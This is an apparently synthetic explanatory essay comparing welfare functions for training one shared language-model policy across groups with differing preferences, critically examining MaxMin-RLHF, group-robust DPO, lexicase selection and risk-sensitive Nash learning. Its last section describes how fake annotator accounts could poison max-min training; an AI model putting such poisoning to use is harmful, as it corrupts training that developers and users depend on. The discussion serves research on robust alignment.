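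Several recipes from 2026 normalise each reward before adding them together. *Can Textual Reasoning Improve the Performance of MLLMs on Fine-grained Visual Classification?* (2026) does so because its format reward is easy to earn and could otherwise outweigh the accuracy reward. *Scaling Retrieval-Augmented Reasoning with Parallel Search and Explicit Merging* (2026) uses GDPO for search agents, and *Decomposer* (2026) describes it for turning music into computer programs. *APE* (2026), which improves prompts for image generators, uses GRPO for a single reward and GDPO for several. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) shows that this change takes one setting in TRL, a library for training language models.

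The rewards in these recipes mostly measure qualities such as correctness, format and length, so the recipes' success is little evidence of how well the same arithmetic would work for resolving conflicts between groups of people.

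## Should a shared policy be trained for the group it serves worst?

Some text has to be the same for everybody, such as a summary of a public meeting or a reply from a chatbot that knows nothing about its user. If groups want different things from that text, somebody has to decide how much one group's gain can make up for another's loss. Economists call a rule for this a welfare function. It takes each group's utility under a policy and returns one number.

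### Four goals compared

The table shows four possible policies for three equally large groups, with invented utilities out of ten.

| Policy | Group A | Group B | Group C | Average | Nash welfare | Generalised Gini | Lowest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| W | 10 | 10 | 2 | **7.33** | 5.85 | 5.2 | 2 |
| X | 10 | 8 | 3 | 7.00 | **6.21** | 5.2 | 3 |
| Y | 8 | 7 | 4 | 6.33 | 6.07 | **5.3** | 4 |
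| Z | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5.00 | 5.00 | 5.0 | **5** |

Maximizing average utility leads to W, which serves C badly. The max-min objective, which maximizes the lowest utility, leads to Z, although A and B get half of what they would get under W.

Nash welfare and the generalised Gini function fall between these two. Vamplew and colleagues give both formulas for d groups with utilities v₁ to v_d:

$$\text{Nash}(\mathbf v) = \Big(\prod_{i=1}^{d} v_i\Big)^{1/d}, \qquad \text{Gini}_{\mathbf w}(\mathbf v) = \sum_{i=1}^{d} w_i\, v_i^{\uparrow}$$

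Nash welfare multiplies the utilities, so it responds to proportional changes. Moving from W to X lowers B's utility by a fifth and raises C's by half. The product rises because 0.8 × 1.5 = 1.2.

The arrow in the Gini formula means we sort the utilities from lowest to highest before weighting them, and the weights get smaller as the utilities get larger. The table uses weights of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. Equal weights give the average, and a weight of 1 on the lowest utility gives max-min, so a designer can choose any degree of priority for the worst-off.

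### The MaxMin-RLHF loop

Chakraborty and colleagues chose the max-min objective for MaxMin-RLHF. After sorting annotators into groups and fitting a reward model to each, they train one policy for

$$\max_{\pi}\;\min_{u}\;\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}[r_u(y)] - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_0)$$

The training loop has three steps:

1. Estimate the current policy's average reward under each group's reward model.
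2. Find the group with the lowest average.
3. Update the policy with PPO to raise that group's reward, with the usual KL penalty, and return to step 1.

Suppose Ana's group values the sleep plan at 1 and the single line at 0, Ben's group has the opposite values, and the policy gives the plan 90% of the time. Ben's group gets an average reward of 0.1, so the updates make the single line more likely. Once the plan's share drops below half, Ana's group becomes the worst-off and the updates reverse. The policy ends up near an even split. Every reply still disappoints one of the groups, but the result counts as fair because the loop compares average rewards, which are now nearly equal.

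Chakraborty and colleagues compared this loop with single-reward training on Tulu2-7B, again using GPT-4 as both the annotators and the judge. The table shows how often GPT-4, applying each group's criteria, preferred the trained model's answers to the original model's.

| Group | MaxMin-RLHF | Single reward, balanced data | Single reward, 10:1 data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Level of difficulty, larger group | 57.50% | 56.00% | 55.11% |
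| Level of difficulty, smaller group | 60.00% | 51.97% | 45.08% |
| Brevity, larger group | 54.50% | 53.73% | 53.96% |
| Brevity, smaller group | 56.00% | 54.00% | 45.98% |
| Friendliness, larger group | 57.78% | 55.85% | 56.00% |
| Friendliness, smaller group | 55.56% | 52.62% | 45.00% |

Compared with a single reward trained on 10:1 data, MaxMin-RLHF raised win rates for the groups that were smaller in that data by 14.9, 10.0 and 10.6 points. Balancing the data while still using a single reward raised them by 6.9, 8.0 and 7.6 points, which is 46%, 80% and 72% of the gain. Balanced data is also the fairer comparison, because MaxMin-RLHF learned its reward models from users split evenly between the two groups.

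That leaves gains of 8.0, 2.0 and 2.9 points for max-min training itself. With 50 prompts per test, a single win rate has a standard error of about 7 points. MaxMin-RLHF beat balanced training in all six rows, which is mildly encouraging, but the rows aren't independent because they share prompts and a judge. The larger groups lost little, since the best single-reward model at any ratio was at most about a point ahead of MaxMin-RLHF for them.

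Both groups gained in the test on difficulty, which is odd because no single answer could suit both a young child and a PhD student. Some of the improvement was probably in qualities that either group would like, and we can learn little from that part about how max-min training settles a real conflict.

*A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) says that methods such as MaxMin-RLHF and Nash learning make the rule for combining preferences more explicit. It adds that some of their links to social choice theory are still "preprint-level rather than settled practice".

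### When rebalancing is not enough

Rebalancing gives every group the same influence on training, but some groups may need more than that because their preferences are harder to learn. Ramesh, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Group Robust Preference Optimization in Reward-free RLHF*, adjust each group's influence according to how badly the model is doing on its data. (They shorten the name to GRPO, but the method is unrelated to Group Relative Policy Optimization.) They apply max-min to the DPO loss, without separate reward models:

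$$\min_{\pi}\;\max_{g}\;\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}}(\pi, D_g)$$

where D_g is group g's data. Each group has a weight, and the weights add up to 1. After drawing a comparison from group g with loss ℓ, the algorithm multiplies that group's weight by exp(η ℓ N/N_g) and rescales all the weights. N is the total number of comparisons, N_g is the number from group g, and η is a step size. It then updates the policy, scaling the step by the group's new weight and by N/N_g. The factor N/N_g makes up for how seldom the algorithm draws from a small group.

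Suppose two groups start with weights of 0.5 each and have average losses of 0.9 and 0.5. With η = 1 and one average-sized update for each group, the weights become 0.60 and 0.40. If the losses stay the same, the weights become 0.69 and 0.31 after the next round. Unlike the MaxMin-RLHF loop, this algorithm always gives the better-served group some weight.

Ramesh and colleagues compared their method with rebalancing on simulated data containing 300 comparisons. When the groups differed only in size, their method still performed better, but by a smaller margin. When the groups were the same size and one was harder to learn, rebalancing had no effect, while their method reduced the worst group's loss.

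The test on real opinions used the 2-billion-parameter Gemma model, trained on survey questions from Nigeria (572), Egypt (570), India (376), China (309) and Japan (712). For each country, the preferred answer was the one most people there had chosen, and the rejected answer was another option picked at random. Averaged over five runs, the method improved accuracy for the worst-served country and narrowed the gap between countries.

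The second and fifth countries had the worst results at the start, and the base model already had trouble with their answers before this training. If the numbering follows the list above, these were Egypt and Japan. In that case, giving more weight to small groups would have taken weight away from Japan, which had the most data but also some of the worst results.

However, although more training on one country left less for the others, the prompts named the country, so the model could give Egypt and Japan different answers to the same question. The test also used only each country's most popular answer, which removed any long tail of preferences within the country.

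A group's loss can be high because its members disagree with each other, even when the model serves them as well as it can. If they split 50–50 on every pair, no model can get the group's average loss below 0.69, whereas a unanimous group's loss can approach zero. The algorithm would keep adding weight to the divided group even after training could no longer lower its loss. Ramesh and colleagues acknowledge that max-min may be too conservative and may lower average performance, and they offer a version that trades worst-group performance against the average. They also say that their method has no significant advantage when groups are equally large and equally hard to learn.

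### Selecting by one comparison at a time

Both methods need groups. Bahlous-Boldi, Ding and colleagues (2024), in *Pareto-Optimal Learning from Preferences with Hidden Context*, do without them by treating every comparison as an objective of its own. They start with a random pool of candidate reward models or policies and choose among them by lexicase selection:

1. Shuffle the comparisons.
2. Take the first comparison and keep only the candidates that rank its two responses as the person did. If none does, keep them all.
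3. Continue down the list until one candidate is left or the comparisons run out.
4. Reshuffle and select again until there is a new pool, then add small random changes to its members and repeat the whole process.

Suppose Ana prefers the sleep plan to both the single line and the tight paragraph, while Ben prefers the single line to the plan. One candidate agrees with both of Ana's choices, another agrees only with Ben's, and a third agrees only with Ana's choice of the plan over the single line. If Ben's comparison comes first, his candidate wins immediately. In any other order, Ana's candidate wins. The third candidate never wins, because Ana's candidate agrees with that same choice and with her other one.

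Shuffling the comparisons gives rare tastes a chance they don't have under averaging. If a 2% group disagrees with everyone else on every comparison, one of its comparisons comes first in 2% of shuffles, and a candidate that suits the group can then win. A pool of 100 would contain about two such candidates on average, and none 13% of the time. But a careless label is as likely to come first as a sincere one, and the theorem behind the method, that the best policy for each group is Pareto-optimal on the comparisons, assumes no noise.

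In a simulated robotics test, half the comparisons favoured speed and half favoured safe movement. The method found better policies for each preference than a baseline did, and better compromises between the two. Bahlous-Boldi and colleagues then applied the method to a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 reward model, using the jailbreak test from *Distributional Preference Learning*.

| Reward model | Prefers the harmful answer | Accuracy at judging helpfulness |
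|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 25.1% | 68.2% |
| Distributional, mean score | 32.1% | 66.2% |
| Distributional, low percentile | 13.4% | 66.2% |
| Lexicase, mean score | 17.6% | 66.1% |
| Lexicase, 10th percentile | 15.0% | 65.7% |

Lexicase selection did best among the methods that use mean scores. With cautious scoring, its gap to the distributional model was only about three of the 187 test pairs.

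Lexicase selection produces a set of reward models or policies, so developers who need one shared policy still have to combine them. One way is to score each response by the 10th percentile of the scores it gets from the reward models, which is near the low end. This protects a group only if enough of the reward models represent it. If only 2% do, they can all give a response very low scores without changing its 10th percentile.

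### Training against the bad tail

Conditional value at risk (CVaR), a measure from finance, averages all the outcomes in the bad tail instead of taking a single percentile. At level 0.25, it is the mean of the worst quarter of outcomes. Suppose an answer beats eight rival answers with probabilities of 90%, 90%, 80%, 80%, 70%, 70%, 30% and 10%. The mean is 65%, but the CVaR at this level is the average of 30% and 10%, which is 20%. An answer that beats each of the eight with probability 65% has the same mean but a CVaR of 65%. At level 1, CVaR equals the ordinary mean, and at a low enough level it equals the worst outcome.

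*Structure from Strategic Interaction & Uncertainty* (Horwitz, Gonzales and colleagues, 2026) adds such measures to Nash learning. Its risk-sensitive preference games replace an answer's average chance of beating the opposing policy's answers with its CVaR, or with entropic risk, which gives bad outcomes exponentially more weight. Training compares each answer with eight from the opposing policy.

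They motivate this with the long tail of users whose needs differ from the median, but the tail in their main method consists of rival answers. Each win probability is already averaged over people, so an answer that suits everyone except a 2% group may beat a rival 98% of the time and score well under CVaR. Their framework can also measure risk across groups of annotators, but the groups in their experiments were levels of harm.

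#### Does robustness come free?

Horwitz and colleagues say their method achieves "robustness without a performance tax". They tested it on safety prompts with a 2-billion-parameter Gemma model. An answer won a comparison only if an AI judge preferred it and a separate model rated it less harmful. On the worst eighth of 100 random prompts, the best risk-sensitive model won 37.1% of comparisons, while a risk-neutral one won 27.1%.

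That figure rests on 12 or 13 prompts, and the two models' training differed in more than how it handled risk. Training compared each answer with one rival answer for the risk-neutral model and with eight for the risk-sensitive model. Using more rival answers gives a better estimate of how good an answer is, however the developer then uses that estimate.

The gains were also less consistent than the paper suggests. It reports changes in the worst quarter for five risk-sensitive models on four sets of prompts, relative to the one-rival baseline. Seven of the 20 changes were negative. Averaged over the four sets, the best model gained 5.0 points and the other four gained 0.2 to 2.0.

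The appendix includes risk-neutral models that also used eight rivals. On random prompts, they were largely indistinguishable from the risk-sensitive models. On the most harmful prompts, the risk-sensitive models kept an advantage in the tail, so risk sensitivity does seem to matter there. But the appendix also reports that the eight-rival neutral models had some of the highest mean safety and combined win rates on random prompts. This is hard to reconcile with the main text's claim that risk-sensitive models match or exceed them on average. All the eight-rival models had similar preference win rates, so any loss in average performance from risk sensitivity is probably small, but the experiments don't show that it is zero.

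### Who is worst off?

Serving the worst-off group first requires knowing which group that is, and small groups have the least reliable scores. Suppose 31 groups all have a true score of 0.50, but each estimate has a standard error of 0.10. The lowest estimate will typically be about 0.29. Max-min training would then optimise for a group that scored lowest only by chance. Sharing patterns between groups, as Mukherjee and colleagues do, can make the estimates more reliable. The generalised Gini function and CVaR also reduce the problem, since they spread the weight over several low-scoring groups.

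Even perfect estimates may not be comparable between groups. Multiplying C's utilities in the first table by ten changes the max-min choice from Z to W, because C is no longer the lowest-scoring group under any policy. The Nash welfare choice is still X, since every product grows by the same factor, and Vamplew and colleagues report this as an argument for Nash welfare. But adding 10 to C's utilities changes the choice to W under both rules, so neither passes the test that only affine combinations pass. The MaxMin-RLHF loop has this weakness at step 2, because it compares rewards from models whose zero points are arbitrary.

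A different problem arises when almost no policy can please one group. Suppose one policy gives three groups scores of 10, 10 and 1.0, and another gives them 2, 2 and 1.1. Max-min selects the second, even though it lowers two groups' scores by 8 each and raises the third's by only 0.1. Nash welfare and most versions of the Gini function rank the first policy higher.

Brodkey, Tamez and Roth (2026), in *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment*, measure each group's distortion, which is the average utility the group would get from its own best fixed policy divided by the average utility it actually gets. In the example above, if the third group can get at most 1.1, the first policy's distortion for that group is only 1.1, so the group has little to complain about.

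Their algorithm learns a policy that no group would strongly prefer to replace with any single fixed policy. With enough data, every group's distortion is at most D(κ), the bound Gölz and colleagues proved for a whole population under Nash learning. A group's distortion can approach 1 when nearly all its members share a favourite response. Groups may overlap, and the amount of data needed grows only slowly as groups are added. However, the bound requires about 20 times as many users for a 2% group as for a 40% group.

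In a test with people's ratings of four coffees, the worst-served group had an average distortion of 1.08, compared with 1.28 under Nash learning. That corresponds to 93% of the group's best achievable utility instead of 78%. But this policy has access to each user's group memberships, so it can serve groups differently. A policy without that information can't do so well when groups conflict. If two groups each value only one response, and not the same one, any shared policy leaves at least one group with a distortion of 2 or more.

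### What the other groups lose

Protecting a small group can lower the average. If 2% of people are spared a loss of 1 point and everyone else gives up a gain of 1 point, the average falls by 0.96 points, according to a formula from Lee and colleagues.

The downside can be far greater in a long tail. One example is the earlier population with one group of 40% and thirty groups of 2%, if each group values its own favourite response at 1 and the other thirty at 0.

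| Goal | Large group gets its favourite | Each small group gets its favourite | All requests satisfied |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average | 100% | 0% | 40% |
| Nash welfare, counting every person | 40% | 2% | 17% |
| Max-min | 3.2% | 3.2% | 3.2% |

A policy trained with max-min gives all 31 responses equally often, so it serves every group equally badly. A policy trained with Nash welfare gives each response in proportion to the number of people who want it. Neither helps a small group much, because a policy that can't tell who is asking can give only one reply at a time.

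If the example also included a compromise response that everybody values at 0.5, a policy trained to maximize either the max-min objective or the average would choose it every time. Max-min is therefore easier to defend when the groups have a good deal in common than when a long tail of groups want incompatible things.

Defenders of small groups may reply that efficiency isn't the only concern. *Procedural Fairness Failures in RLHF from Preference Averaging* (2026) argues that the way developers construct a training objective should not systematically disadvantage any group. This is a strong objection to an average under which the same people lose on every question, but a weaker argument for max-min, which can take almost everything from the largest group. The paper recommends preserving differences between people while learning rewards, and describes its aim as diagnostic and limited in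 scope.

### Harmful preferences

Max-min also gives priority to groups that a policy is right to serve badly. If a small group wants help with harassing people, a policy that refuses will score very low with that group. The loop will then train the policy to help until some other group scores lower. Averaging would give this group little influence if it made up 2% of users, just as it gives little to a 2% group that wants jokes.

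People could exploit max-min training by inventing a group that the policy appears to serve badly. *Position* (2025) warns that weighting feedback by group to make it more diverse can expose training to poisoning, and that robustness can collapse when only about 5% of the annotations are corrupt. Max-min makes the attack more attractive because a few accounts could redirect most of the training to themselves by claiming to dislike everything the policy does.

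One reply is to decide which preferences count before combining them. Harsanyi, whose theorem supports averaging, later argued that antisocial preferences such as sadism, envy and malice should have no weight. Developers could apply the same idea by first setting a limit on harm, then using a welfare function only to choose among policies within that limit. Someone must still set the limit by looking at what people want and whom it would affect. The rarity of a preference does not show whether it is harmful, because a harmless taste for rhyming answers may be as uncommon as a wish to harass a neighbour.
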